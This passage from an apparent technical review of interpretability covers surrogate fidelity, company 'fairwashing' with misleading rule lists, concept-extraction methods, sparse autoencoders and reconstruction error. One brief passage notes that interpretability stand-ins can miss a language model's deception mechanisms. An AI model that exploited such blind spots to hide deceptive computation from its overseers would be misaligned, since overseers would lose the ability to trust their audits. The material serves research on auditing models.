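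If income and postcode were perfectly correlated, a surrogate could use one while the model used the other, and no sample of real applicants would reveal the difference. Lakkaraju and Bastani prove this with an example in which two features, x₁ and x₂, always have the same value. The model outputs 1 when x₂ ≥ 0, and the surrogate outputs 1 when x₁ ≥ 0. The surrogate has perfect fidelity on the population even though it doesn't use x₂, the feature the model uses.

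Even agreement on every possible input would not prove that the methods are the same, as the Clock and Pizza networks show.

### Misleading surrogates

Lakkaraju and Bastani also built misleading surrogates for a realistic task, using records of about 32,000 defendants released on bail in the United States. They asked 47 law students which facts a model should use to predict whether a defendant would flee or commit another crime. The students most wanted the model to use previous time in jail and previous failures to appear in court, and to leave out race and gender. Lakkaraju and Bastani then built a readable model that used race and gender and ignored the two preferred facts. They showed each participant either this model or one of three surrogates, and asked whether the participant would trust the model enough to deploy it.

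| What participants saw | Fidelity | Mentions race and gender | Mentions jail and court record | Would trust the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model itself | 100% | Yes | No | 9.1% |
| Surrogate | 98.9% | Yes | Yes | 10% |
| Surrogate | 97.3% | No | No | 70% |
| Surrogate | 98.2% | No | Yes | 88% |

Fidelity hardly varies between the surrogates, while trust ranges from 10% to 88%. Only 41 students took part in this stage, about ten per row, so the percentages are rough, but the difference is too large for the small sample to explain. It appeared even though the instructions warned participants that the explanations showed correlations, not causes. Lakkaraju and Bastani attribute the effect to correlated features. When the permitted features are enough to reconstruct the forbidden ones, a surrogate can leave out race and still match a model that uses it.

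A company could exploit this deliberately. Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues (2019), in *Fairwashing*, coined that word for creating the false impression that a model respects ethical values. They measure unfairness as the difference between two groups in the share of people who get the favourable answer. Their algorithm, LaundryML, searches for short rule lists that minimize

(1 − β) × disagreement with the model + β × unfairness + λ × number of rules,

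where β and λ set how much fairness and brevity count. It produces many candidates, and the company can then pick the most convenient. For a model that predicts who earns over 50,000 dollars a year, with an unfairness of 0.13 between men and women, LaundryML found a list with 90.8% fidelity and an unfairness of 0.058. The list made gender look unimportant. An auditing tool ranked gender as the second most influential feature in the original model and the least influential in the rule list. The result was weaker for a model that predicts re-offending, where halving the unfairness from 0.17 to 0.08 brought fidelity down to 74.8%.

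High fidelity does little to prevent a surrogate from hiding a model's unfairness. Reducing unfairness from 0.13 to 0.058 means changing the decision for about 7% of the people in one group. If that group is a third of the population, the changes affect only 2.4% of all decisions, so a surrogate could in principle hide more than half of the unfairness and still have a fidelity above 97%.

In a 2021 follow-up, Aïvodji and colleagues tested four datasets, several kinds of model and four definitions of unfairness. Surrogates less than half as unfair as the model had fidelities above 92% for income, 96% for bank marketing, 90% for credit card defaults and 81% for re-offending. The credit card figure is less alarming than it looks, because those models had an unfairness of at most 0.04, which left little to hide. The re-offending models were much more unfair, with scores of 0.14 to 0.31, and hiding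 half of that reduced fidelity more.

Most manipulated surrogates would pass an audit that tested them on people the company hadn't seen when building them, because Aïvodji and colleagues found that fidelity and unfairness stayed about the same on new people. Fidelity would often stay high if the model changed, too. One surrogate that agreed with a neural network 95% of the time agreed with three other types of model 93% to 95% of the time. Aïvodji and colleagues conclude that fidelity alone can be a misleading measure of an explanation's quality. They suggest also computing the range of unfairness possible at a given fidelity. A wide range means that the company had plenty of room to choose its surrogate.

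### Familiar and unfamiliar inputs

A surrogate can fail on unusual inputs even when nobody intends to mislead. Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) tested this with small transformers in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*. Their surrogates were copies of the model with one part simplified, a common first step in working out what a network does.

Friedman and colleagues first trained transformers to predict the closing brackets in strings such as ([]){}, with 20 types of bracket nested up to ten deep. The second layer's attention head finds the most recent bracket that is still open by comparing lists of 32 numbers that encode, among other things, how deeply each bracket is nested. The researchers reduced these lists to the four dimensions that captured most of their variation on training data. On arrangements of brackets that had occurred in training,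 the simplified model made the same prediction as the original nearly 100% of the time. On new arrangements, the original was still almost perfectly accurate, but the simplified model often made different predictions.

This appears to be because the simplification kept coarse information, such as whether a bracket sits at an odd or even depth, but lost finer distinctions between depths. The coarse information was enough for the familiar strings, which were also shorter. A researcher who studied only the simplified model would have underestimated how well the original performs on new cases.

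Friedman and colleagues also tested a simplification that erred in the other direction. It made the attention head attend only to its highest-scoring bracket, instead of spreading some attention over others. This version matched the original closely on new arrangements but did slightly better than the original on strings nested more than ten deep, so anyone relying on it would have missed some of the model's failures.

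Larger models, trained to predict the next character of Java programs, showed a similar gap when Friedman and colleagues tested them on JavaScript, PHP and Go. In the worst case, simplifying one attention head reduced agreement with the original model to 75% on Java and to as little as 61% on another language. These figures apply to words that had appeared earlier in the program, which the head seems to help copy. The gap was smaller for spaces and keywords, which can be predicted from nearby characters, and no gap was visible for Java programs with deeper nesting. The models were all tiny by current standards, and each experiment simplified only one component, so the size of the effect in a large language model is unknown.

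*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research for AI safety, calls the same weakness the "proxy fidelity problem". If researchers search a readable stand-in for a language model and find no mechanism for deception, they can't conclude that the language model has none, because it may compute the same outputs in another way. The stand-in may also contain mechanisms that the original lacks.

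### Rudin's objection and the replies

Rudin argues that surrogates are a bad basis for explanation, however often they agree with the model. If a surrogate matched the model perfectly, nobody would need the model. If it agrees 90% of the time, it is wrong 10% of the time, and people who can't tell which explanations are wrong can't trust any of them. Even a surrogate that matches the model almost perfectly may use completely different features. Rudin therefore proposes calling surrogates "summaries of predictions" or "trends" instead of explanations.

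The point about perfect surrogates is persuasive for the model's owner. The loan network from the first section reduces to one exact rule about income and debt, so a bank could use that rule and discard the network. But the bank decides which model to run, and auditors and rejected applicants still need to know how that model behaves.

Anyone who can run both the surrogate and the model can check whether they agree on a particular applicant, and withhold the explanation when they don't. This weakens the point about the 10%, at least for disagreements in output. The check does not catch wrong explanations where the outputs match but the reasons differ, as with the income rule for most of the bank's applicants.

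Letting people question the model may reduce that danger, but only if they ask about the right feature. Lakkaraju and Bastani gave six more law students an interactive version of the bail explanations, which let them ask, for instance, how the model treated defendants of different races. Only one of the six trusted the model. The group is very small, but the result is close to the 9.1% who trusted the model after seeing the model itself, and far from the 88% who trusted it after seeing the most misleading surrogate.

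Rudin's solution, to use a readable model from the start, works only if such a model is accurate enough. Ramon and colleagues cite earlier studies in which it wasn't: with data such as web browsing or Facebook likes, thousands of features each contribute a little, and using fewer of them made predictions worse. But one of their own models predicted the gender of users of a Czech social network with 82.7% accuracy, and they report extracting from it a small tree with 94.4% accuracy and 77.2% fidelity. They conclude that this problem needs no post-hoc extraction, as Rudin would expect. The reported numbers are somewhat suspect, because they imply that the tree repeated almost none of the model's mistakes, even though Ramon and colleagues had fitted it to the model's answers.

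### Fidelity against accuracy

The Czech example also shows that two goals of rule extraction can conflict. Bonasera and Carrizosa report that Zhou argued that these goals are distinct, and that researchers should judge the rules by fidelity if they want to understand a model's predictions, but by accuracy on new cases if they want a readable model to use in its place.

Fidelity and accuracy conflict whenever the model makes mistakes, because a surrogate with perfect fidelity repeats them all. If the model is right 83% of the time, a surrogate that is always right has a fidelity of only 83%. With two possible answers, the surrogate loses fidelity each time it corrects one of the model's mistakes. Pruning rules for accuracy, as Alsowail and colleagues did with their clinical networks, can therefore lower fidelity. Bonasera and Carrizosa note that earlier work on extracting rules from tree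 ensembles, which combine the predictions of many decision trees, compared methods by predictive performance and neglected fidelity.

### External and internal fidelity

All the scores so far measure what Bonasera and Carrizosa call external fidelity, the match between a surrogate's outputs and the model's. Internal fidelity is the match between their decision processes, which is close to faithfulness. It is much harder to assess. One general method ranks the features by their importance to the model and by their importance to the surrogate, then compares the rankings with a statistic such as Kendall's τ:

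τ = (pairs of features in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs.

Kendall's τ ranges from −1 for reversed rankings to 1 for identical ones. The postcode example has two features and so only one pair to compare. The model depends on postcode and the surrogate on income, so their feature rankings are reversed and τ is −1, even though external fidelity is 95%.

However, the method relies on good importance scores, and Bonasera and Carrizosa warn that these scores can be misleading when features are correlated, the same situation in which surrogates are misleading.

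Schneider and colleagues make a similar distinction for explanations that give each feature a relevance score. Decision fidelity measures whether someone could work out the model's decision from the input and the explanation. Explanation fidelity compares the scores with those of a trusted reference explanation:

1 − ‖reference − explanation‖ / ‖reference‖,

where ‖·‖ is the length of the list of scores, treated as a vector. If the reference gives postcode 0.8 and income 0.2, and a bank reports 0 and 0.2, explanation fidelity is about 0.03. Decision fidelity can still be high if income is enough to guess the decision. The obstacle, as with other tests of faithfulness, is that researchers rarely have a trustworthy reference.

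Importance rankings also show only which features matter, and two models can use the same features in different ways. The Clock and the Pizza both depend equally on the two numbers they add, so a comparison of feature importance would show no difference between them.

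## Extracting concepts from activations

Output agreement can't distinguish two networks that reach the same answers in different ways, so researchers also look for concepts in the activations. Some methods start from a concept that a person has chosen and look for the feature that represents it. Others first split the activations into features, which people then name.

### Encoders and decoders

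Kůr and colleagues describe many of these methods in a common form. An encoder E takes the activation h(x) and returns a value for each concept. A decoder D turns those values back into an approximate activation. Feeding the result to the rest of the network gives a new model,

f<sub>A</sub>(x) = g(D(E(h(x)))),

which gives the same outputs as the original if the decoder rebuilds every activation exactly. The next section covers what happens when it doesn't.

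The decoder is often a dictionary, a list of directions with one entry per concept. Suppose a layer of an image classifier has two neurons, and a researcher has found three entries: stripes at (1, 0), hooves at (0, 1) and grass at (0.6, 0.8). A photograph of a meadow produces the activation (3, 4).

The encoder in this example multiplies the activation by each entry, number by number, and adds up the products. This gives 3 for stripes, 4 for hooves and 3 × 0.6 + 4 × 0.8 = 5 for grass. It then keeps only the largest value, so E(h(x)) = (0, 0, 5). The decoder multiplies each entry by its value and adds the results, which gives 5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3, 4), the original activation. If g scores the class "meadow" by adding the first number to twice the second, the original model and the rebuilt one both output 11.

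Someone reading the neurons one at a time would conclude that the photograph showed stripes and hooves. That description also rebuilds the activation exactly, because 3 × (1, 0) + 4 × (0, 1) = (3, 4). The encoder picks grass only because it can keep just one entry. A close-up of a zebra with stripes at strength 3 and hooves at strength 4 would produce the same activation, so the encoder would label it grass too.

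### Single neurons

The simplest approach treats each neuron as a feature. Network Dissection (2017) uses images in which people have marked the regions that contain a concept, and checks which neurons are active in those regions. In the encoder-decoder form, E and D both copy the activation unchanged, so the rebuilt model is identical to the original.

But one neuron can respond to unrelated things. A 2023 article in the Transformer Circuits Thread describes a neuron in the vision model Inception v1 that responds to the faces of cats and the fronts of cars. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic. The usual explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving them overlapping directions. The three-entry dictionary is a small example of this, since grass activates both neurons.

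### Concept activation vectors

In *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) look for a concept along any direction in a layer's activation space, not just along single neurons. Their method, TCAV, starts with a set of examples of the concept, such as photographs of striped objects, and a set of random images. A linear classifier learns to separate the activations that the two sets produce in that layer. The concept activation vector v is the unit vector perpendicular to the classifier's boundary, pointing towards the side with the concept examples.

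The vector shows where the network represents stripes, but not whether stripes affect its decisions. For that, Kim and colleagues calculate how the score for a class k changes when the activation moves slightly in the direction v:

S<sub>k</sub>(x) = lim<sub>ε→0</sub> [g<sub>k</sub>(h(x) + εv) − g<sub>k</sub>(h(x))] / ε = ∇g<sub>k</sub>(h(x)) · v.

Here g<sub>k</sub> is the network's score for class k, and the gradient ∇g<sub>k</sub> lists how fast that score changes with each number in the activation. If v is (0.6, 0.8) and the gradient is (2, −1), the sensitivity is 2 × 0.6 − 1 × 0.8 = 0.4, so a small step towards the concept raises the score. The TCAV score is the share of the class's images for which the sensitivity is positive:

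TCAV = (number of x in class k with S<sub>k</sub>(x) > 0) / (number of x in class k).

A TCAV score of 0.9 for stripes and zebras means that a step towards stripes would raise the zebra score in 90% of zebra photographs. Because only the sign of the effect counts, a concept with a tiny positive effect on every photograph scores 1. If g<sub>k</sub> is linear, as it often is at the last layer, the gradient is the same for every image, so the TCAV score can only be 0 or 1.

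Even a random collection of images yields a vector, so Kim and colleagues repeat the training, typically 500 times, with different random images for comparison. They keep a concept only if its scores consistently differ from 0.5. In one layer of the image classifier GoogLeNet, "dotted" got a high score for zebras but failed this test.

Kim and colleagues also tested TCAV on networks for which they could check what the network relied on. They trained four networks to recognise zebras, cabs and cucumbers in captioned photographs, and varied how often the caption was wrong. They then removed the captions, which would lower the accuracy of any network that relied on them. For cabs, all four networks relied mainly on the picture, and TCAV gave the same result. For cucumbers, accuracy without captions rose as the training captions became less reliable, and so did the TCAV score for the picture.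 Fifty people used saliency maps, which highlight important pixels, to judge what the networks relied on. They were right 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

This is good evidence that TCAV can rank two concepts that a researcher already suspects, but TCAV can't reveal a concept that nobody thought to test. It can also expose a model's mistakes. In a network that grades diabetic eye disease, TCAV showed that one type of aneurysm was important for the mild grade, although doctors associate it with a more severe one. The network did often grade mild cases too severely.

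In Kůr and colleagues' formulation, TCAV's encoder outputs 1 if an activation is on the concept's side of the boundary and 0 otherwise. TCAV has no decoder, so there is no rebuilt model to compare with the original.

### Matrix factorization

Matrix factorization needs no labelled concepts. A researcher runs many images through the network and puts the activations in a table A, with a row for each image and a column for each neuron, then approximates it by a product of two smaller tables:

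A ≈ UW.

Each row of W is a concept's direction in the activations. Each row of U lists how much of each concept one image contains. In the earlier example, (3, 4) is a row of A, (0, 0, 5) is the matching row of U, and W holds the three dictionary entries. In practice there are usually far fewer concepts than neurons. Non-negative matrix factorization chooses U and W, with no negative entries, to minimize the squared difference between A and UW. Concepts can therefore add to one another but never cancel out. For a new image, the method keeps W fixed and finds the row of U that fits best. This search is the encoder, and multiplying by W is the decoder.

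ICE, the version in *Invertible Concept-based Explanations for CNN Models with Non-negative Concept Activation Vectors* (Zhang, Madumal and colleagues, 2020), gives every position in an image its own row in A, so it can also show where a concept appears. ICE works best on the last layer before the network averages over positions and applies a linear formula. There, each concept has a fixed weight for each class. The weight of grass for the class "meadow" is 0.6 × 1 + 0.8 × 2 = 2.2, so a grass value of 5 contributes 11 to the score. The contributions and the formula's constant add up exactly to the rebuilt model's score, which differs from the original model's score by whatever the concepts don't capture.

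Zhang and colleagues compared three ways of factorizing the activations of ResNet50, with 5 to 50 concepts per class. Principal component analysis, which allows negative values, agreed best with the original model. Non-negative factorization came close but fell further behind as the number of concepts grew, and clustering, which assigns each position to a single concept, agreed least. In experiments with people, however, the non-negative concepts were the easiest to interpret.

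*CRAFT* (Fel, Picard and colleagues, 2022) applies the same factorization to random crops of images. It uses all the images that the model assigns to a class, including misclassified ones, because the goal is to explain the model, not the labels. ResNet50 classified a photograph of an astronaut on the Moon as "shovel", and the two most influential concepts were dirt and ski pants, which often appear in photographs of people shovelling. When a concept is hard to understand, CRAFT takes the 10% of crops that contain the most of it and factorizes their activations at an earlier layer, which splits the concept into parts.

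To rank concepts by importance, CRAFT multiplies each concept's value by a random number between 0 and 1, rebuilds the activation and records the output Y. The importance of concept i is its total Sobol index,

S<sub>i</sub> = E[Var(Y | all multipliers except i)] / Var(Y),

which is the share of the output's variance that remains, on average, when every other concept stays fixed.

Fel and colleagues tested this ranking by rebuilding the activation from only the most important concepts and measuring how quickly the class score rose as they added more. In a second test, they removed the most important concepts first and measured how quickly the score fell. On more than 100,000 images, the Sobol ranking produced steeper changes in both tests than a ranking by TCAV. The comparison favours the Sobol index because the index is calculated by weakening concepts and observing the output, which is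 almost the same procedure as the tests. Still, both tests run the network's later layers on altered activations, so they show which concepts those layers respond to, though not that the earlier layers built the activation from those concepts.

CRAFT's practical value varied by task. Fel and colleagues asked people to predict a classifier's output on new images. When the classifier distinguished huskies from wolves, people who had seen CRAFT's explanations were right 94% of the time, compared with 62% for people who had seen none. When it distinguished two kinds of fox, the explanations didn't help: people who had seen them were right 52% of the time, compared with 60% for people who hadn't.

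### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder also learns a dictionary, but usually one with many more entries than the activation has numbers. It allows for superposition by using only a few entries at a time. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, give the standard design. With a = h(x), the encoder and decoder are

z = ReLU(W<sub>enc</sub>(a − b<sub>pre</sub>) + b<sub>enc</sub>)

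â = W<sub>dec</sub>z + b<sub>pre</sub>.

The encoder subtracts a learned offset from the activation, multiplies by a weight matrix, adds a bias and sets negative results to zero. The columns of W<sub>dec</sub> are the dictionary entries, and the decoder adds them up in the amounts given by z. Training adjusts both matrices and both offsets to minimize

L = ‖a − â‖² + λ‖z‖₁.

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second penalizes the sum of the values in z, and λ sets its weight.

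Because of the penalty, describing the activation as grass gives a lower loss than describing it as stripes with hooves. Both descriptions rebuild (3, 4) exactly, but the values for stripes and hooves add up to 7, while the value for grass alone is 5. The penalty also makes active values too small. With λ = 1, the loss for this activation is lowest when the grass value is 4.5, which gives an error of 0.25 and a penalty of 4.5. The rebuilt activation is then (2.7, 3.6), and the score for "meadow" drops from 11 to 9.9.

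Gao and colleagues avoid this shrinkage with a variant called TopK. Its encoder,

z = TopK(W<sub>enc</sub>(a − b<sub>pre</sub>)),

keeps the k largest values and sets the rest to zero, so the loss needs only the reconstruction error. The worked example at the start of this section used k = 1. In their tests, TopK gave better reconstructions than the standard design for the same number of active entries. However, k is the same for every activation, even though some may contain more concepts than others. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, use another variant, JumpReLU, which gives each entry its own learned threshold. Values above the threshold stay unchanged and the rest become zero, so the number of active entries can vary.

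Large dictionaries are hard to train because many entries die, meaning they stop activating. Gao and colleagues found that up to 90% of entries could die. They reduced the problem by initializing the encoder as the transpose of the decoder and adding a loss term that trains dead entries to reconstruct what the active ones miss. Their largest dictionary, trained on GPT-4 activations, had 16 million entries, of which only 7% were dead.

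The training loss rewards a short description of each activation but does not refer to concepts, so a person or another language model has to name the dictionary entries afterwards by looking at the texts that activate them. Some entries match familiar concepts. Gao and colleagues collected 61 yes-or-no classification tasks, such as identifying sentiment or language, and found that the best single dictionary entry generally predicted the answer better than the best single number in the original activation.

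### Transcoders

A sparse autoencoder describes the activation at one point in the network but not how a layer produced it. A transcoder has the same parts and a different target. It reads a layer's input a and tries to reproduce the layer's output m(a), so its loss is

L = ‖m(a) − D(E(a))‖² + λ‖E(a)‖₁.

The middle layer of the loan network turns an income of 3 and a debt of 1 into the activation (2, 0). An autoencoder trained on that activation has to reconstruct (2, 0) from (2, 0) itself, while a transcoder has to produce it from the layer's input, (3, 1). A transcoder entry can do this by subtracting debt from income, setting negative results to zero and multiplying the result by (1, 0). Each transcoder entry therefore links a condition on the layer's input to a contribution to its output, which helps in tracing a computation through several layers.

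A transcoder also has an encoder E and a decoder D, but it replaces a layer m instead of rebuilding an activation. If h is everything before the layer and g everything after it, the original model is g(m(h(x))) and the new one is again g(D(E(h(x)))). A transcoder is a surrogate for one layer, and like any surrogate, it can match the original's outputs while computing them differently. In a cross-layer transcoder, each entry can contribute to the outputs of several later layers at once. This gives it even more freedom to divide the computation differently from the network, so it can turn a chain of steps into a sum of single steps.

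### The dispute over neurons

Each neuron in a transformer's feed-forward layer has a fixed output direction, and the layer's output is the sum of these directions, each multiplied by its neuron's activation. The directions therefore already form a kind of dictionary, and in 2026 researchers disagreed about whether a second, learned dictionary was necessary.

The argument for learned dictionaries is based on superposition and the poor results of early attempts to interpret individual neurons. In 2023, Anthropic rated the neurons of a small language model for interpretability, and the median neuron scored 0 out of 14. That year, OpenAI could interpret about 1.7% of neurons in a similar project, by its most generous measure. In 2026, He et al. still cited superposition as their reason for training dictionaries on the Qwen3 models.

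Nick Cammarata, who started that OpenAI project and works at the interpretability company Goodfire, now argues the opposite. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata estimated that about 90% of the neurons in Qwen3-32B have one main job, counting positive and negative activations separately. Another 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained. Cammarata thinks many apparently random mixtures arise as a neuron's role spreads during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy" and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Cammarata also attributes the confusing late layers of Inception v1 to flaws in its architecture, and reports that 99% to 100% of last-layer neurons are easy to interpret in a version with these flaws fixed. The 90% figure is a rough estimate from preliminary audits, and Cammarata acknowledges that it depends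 on how much weight weak activations get and on what counts as one job.

Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, studied another model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. It is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token (a word or part of a word) through only a few of its many subnetworks, or experts. When they switched off the 92.2% of expert neurons with the weakest activations on each token, the model's loss, a measure of its prediction error, rose by only 2.9%. They also had AI agents describe each neuron. A second model used the descriptions to predict with 95% accuracy whether a neuron would be active in a passage, though the comparison passages were random text, which makes the task easier than separating closely related passages.

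*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, Anthropic, 2026) examines what a neuron adds to the model's output as well as what activates it. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is active in passages about a password-cracking tool and about the author of a Gospel. It promotes the word "John" in both cases, for John the Ripper and for Saint John, although it looks polysemantic if one considers only what activates it. Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. This claim is narrower than Cammarata's, because a neuron could still contribute different concepts on different occasions.

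Readable neurons may still be too numerous to give a readable explanation. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models need on each token to keep the rise in loss to 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed falls from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed rises from about 14,000 to 286,000. The same post reports that the model Tigges and colleagues tested needs 12% of its active neurons, not 7.8%, once the count includes an always-on expert that they had left untouched. Even if every neuron description were clear, explaining a single token in the largest Gemma 3 model would require reading hundreds of thousands of descriptions.

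Learned dictionaries look far sparser, since He and colleagues aim for about 80 or 160 active entries per activation. But each dictionary covers a single point in the network, and its reconstructions lose some information, so the two counts are not directly comparable. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that feed-forward neurons are as sparse a basis as sparse autoencoders, and uses these neurons to trace which parts of a model affect its output.

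In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) selected neurons by what activates them and what they contribute, without training anything. The neurons were usually worse at detecting harmful text than classifiers trained on labelled examples, but about as good as trained methods at changing a model's behaviour.

One clear advantage of neurons over a learned dictionary is that together they reproduce the layer exactly, so a description that keeps them all has no reconstruction error. But a description short enough to read has to leave most of them out, so it needs the same checks against the original model as any other.

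## Reconstruction error and what it leaves out

A list of concepts short enough to read usually loses some of the information in the activation it describes. To measure the loss, researchers rebuild the activation from the concepts, then either compare it with the original or run the rest of the network on it and compare the output with the network's original output.

### Error and explained variance

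The mean squared error is the average squared distance between an activation a and its reconstruction â:

MSE = E‖a − â‖².

This number depends on the scale of the activations, so researchers usually divide it by their variance, the average squared distance from the mean activation ā:

explained variance = 1 − E‖a − â‖² / E‖a − ā‖².

This is the R² used earlier for surrogates, applied to activations instead of outputs, so a perfect reconstruction again scores 1. The formula is the same whether â is reconstructed from a list of concept values or from an English sentence describing a.

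In the previous section, the penalty of a sparse autoencoder shrank the meadow activation (3, 4) to (2.7, 3.6). The same penalty would shrink the activation for a photograph that contains only stripes from (1, 0) to (0.5, 0). Both squared errors are 0.25. The mean of the two activations is (2, 2), and each lies at a squared distance of 5 from it, so the explained variance is 1 − 0.25/5 = 95%. Some researchers divide by the average squared length of the activations instead, which is 13 here and raises the score to 98%.

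### Measures on the patched model

The rebuilt model of the previous section is also called the patched model. The usual measure of a language model's quality is cross-entropy loss, the average of −log₂ p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. The added loss is the patched model's loss minus the original's. If the original gives the right token a probability of 1/2 and the patched model gives it 1/4, the loss for that token rises from 1 bit to 2.

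Added loss considers only the right token. Suppose the original gives it a probability of 0.5 and gives two wrong tokens 0.4 and 0.1, while the patched model swaps the two wrong ones. The added loss is zero although the predictions differ. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compares all the probabilities:

KL(p‖q) = Σ p log₂(p/q),

where p is the original's probability for each token and q the patched model's. Here it is 0.4 × 2 − 0.1 × 2 = 0.6 bits.

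Many papers convert the added loss into a percentage called loss recovered:

loss recovered = (baseline loss − patched loss) / (baseline loss − original loss).

Loss recovered depends on the baseline, which is the loss after destroying the activation, and there is more than one way to destroy it. Suppose the original loss is 3 bits and the patched loss is 3.5. Replacing every activation with zeros might raise the loss to 13 bits, because the later layers never received such an input in training. Loss recovered is then 9.5/10 = 95%. Replacing every activation with the mean might raise the loss to only 5 bits, which makes loss recovered 1.5/2 = 75%. The patched model is the same in both cases, but the higher baseline loss gives the dictionary a higher score. The added loss is 0.5 bits whichever baseline is used.

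### From reconstruction error to output error

Kůr and colleagues prove a relationship between these errors, measuring each as a root mean squared error (the square root of the average squared distance). In the earlier notation, h produces the activation, E and D are the encoder and decoder, and g is the rest of the network.

- The reconstruction error is the distance between h(x) and D(E(h(x))).
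- The fidelity error is the distance between the original output f(x) and the rebuilt model's output g(D(E(h(x)))).
- The completeness error is the smallest distance from f(x) that any function of the concept values E(h(x)) can achieve.

They also assume a limit L on how strongly g can amplify a change, so that ‖g(z) − g(z′)‖ ≤ L‖z − z′‖ for any two activations z and z′. Then

completeness error ≤ fidelity error ≤ L × reconstruction error.

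The right-hand inequality follows from taking z as the original activation and z′ as its reconstruction. The two outputs then differ by at most L times the distance between the activations. This bound holds for every input, so it still holds after squaring, averaging and taking the root. The left-hand inequality holds because decoding the concepts and then applying g is one function of the concept values, so the best such function does at least as well.

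The two photographs illustrate all three errors. If g adds the first number to twice the second, then L = √5, or about 2.24. The original model outputs 11 and 1, and the rebuilt model outputs 9.9 and 0.5. The reconstruction error is 0.5, so the fidelity error can be at most about 1.12, and it is actually about 0.85. The completeness error is 0, because a different final step could add the missing 0.5 back to each active concept and recover both outputs.

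Yeh and colleagues introduced the idea of completeness in 2020. They trained a function to turn concept values back into activations, then scored a set of concepts by how accurately the network could classify inputs from those activations. They compared the results with the correct labels, so concepts scored higher if they fixed the model's mistakes. Kůr and colleagues compare the results with the model's own outputs instead.

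The chain of inequalities is about the model's outputs, not the reasons for them. An encoder that copies the activation unchanged has zero error on all three measures but explains nothing. An encoder that returns only the model's final output has zero completeness error and also explains nothing. A small error also doesn't show that the concepts have a clear meaning, or that they are the features the network uses.

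The upper limit is also loose in practice. Kůr and colleagues tested five extraction methods on ResNet-50, with 5, 25 and 50 concepts. The fidelity error was about a quarter of the limit before the final layer and about a tenth one stage earlier. Most of the reconstruction error lay in directions that hardly affect the output, and errors at different positions in the image partly cancelled. The best final steps they could fit to the concept values reduced the fidelity error by at most about 9%, so the ordinary decoder lost little of the information in the concepts. In these tests g was a linear formula with a known L. When g contains many layers, multiplying the layers' separate limits gives a valid L, but it may be far too large to be useful.

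### High variance, no effect

Suppose an activation consists of two independent numbers, u and v, with mean zero and variances of 100 and 1, respectively. The rest of the network outputs only v, so L is 1. One explanation reconstructs the activation as (u, 0), and another reconstructs it as (0, v).

| Kept | Explained variance | Completeness error | Fidelity error | L × reconstruction error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
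| u | 99% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| v | 1% | 0 | 0 | 10 |

Suppose the network approves a loan when v is positive. The model rebuilt from the first explanation always outputs 0, so it refuses every loan. The second explanation misses 99% of the variance but preserves every decision.

Both cases satisfy the inequality. When only v remains, the limit of 10 is correct but far above the actual error of 0. When only u remains, the limit of 1 is exact, and it looks small only until one compares it with the output, whose standard deviation is also 1. Squaring the inequality and dividing by the variance of the output makes the comparison explicit:

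unexplained share of output ≤ L² × (variance of activation / variance of output) × unexplained share of activation.

In this example the multiplier is 101. The explained variance would have to reach 99.9% to guarantee that the rebuilt model reproduces 90% of the output variance. If u were ten times larger, 99.9% would no longer be enough, even though the network would compute the same thing.

### Massive activations

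Real language models have directions like u. A few of their activation values can be enormous at certain tokens, almost regardless of what the text is about. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, studied ten language models with 70 million to 70 billion parameters. In the middle layers, a single direction, the first principal component, accounted for 70% to 99.9% of the variance.

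They call the variance in all other directions content variance. If w is the share of variance along the dominant direction, the unexplained share splits into two parts:

total unexplained = w × unexplained along the dominant direction + (1 − w) × unexplained content.

The dictionaries rebuild the dominant direction almost perfectly, so the first part is close to zero, and the usual score understates the content error by a factor of about 1/(1 − w), or about 890 in Qwen-2.5-7B. Delisle and Tan's dictionaries for this model explain 99.96% of the total variance but miss 33.0% of the content variance. Across the models they tested, dictionaries with 64 active entries missed 12% to 33% of the content variance.

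The size of the problem depends on how researchers prepare the activations. OpenAI's dictionaries for GPT-2 rescale each token's activation first, and their content error is then 1.03 times the total error. Measured on the activations before rescaling, the ratio is 10.9. For Qwen Scope, another published collection, the median ratio is 98.8, but it drops to about 1.03 when the most extreme 0.8% of activations are removed from the test. In Llama-3.1-8B, leaving out the first token of each text reduces the dominant direction's share of the variance from 97% to 3%, whereas in Qwen-2.5-7B the share stays at 99.7%. An explained-variance figure therefore means little without a description of the preprocessing and of which tokens were included.

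As a remedy, Delisle and Tan remove the dominant direction before training the dictionary and add it back to the reconstruction. In ordinary dictionaries for three of the models, about 63 of the 64 entries active at tokens with massive activations were features at least slightly aligned with that direction. Removing it before training reduced the content error by 33.9% in Qwen-2.5-7B and by 0.8% to 4.9% in the other models. It also reduced the damage to the patched model by up to 44%.

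"Content" here means everything outside the dominant direction, and some of it may be as irrelevant to the output as u. The dominant direction also has a function, since massive activations draw the attention of later layers to particular tokens. The corrected score is harder to inflate, but it still weights each remaining direction by its variance, not by its effect on the output.

### Structure in the leftover error

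Gao and colleagues observed that reconstruction error seems to level off above zero as dictionaries grow. Starting from this observation, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) found in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* that much of the remaining error is predictable. This matters because if the error were random noise, little could be done about it and it could be ignored without much loss.

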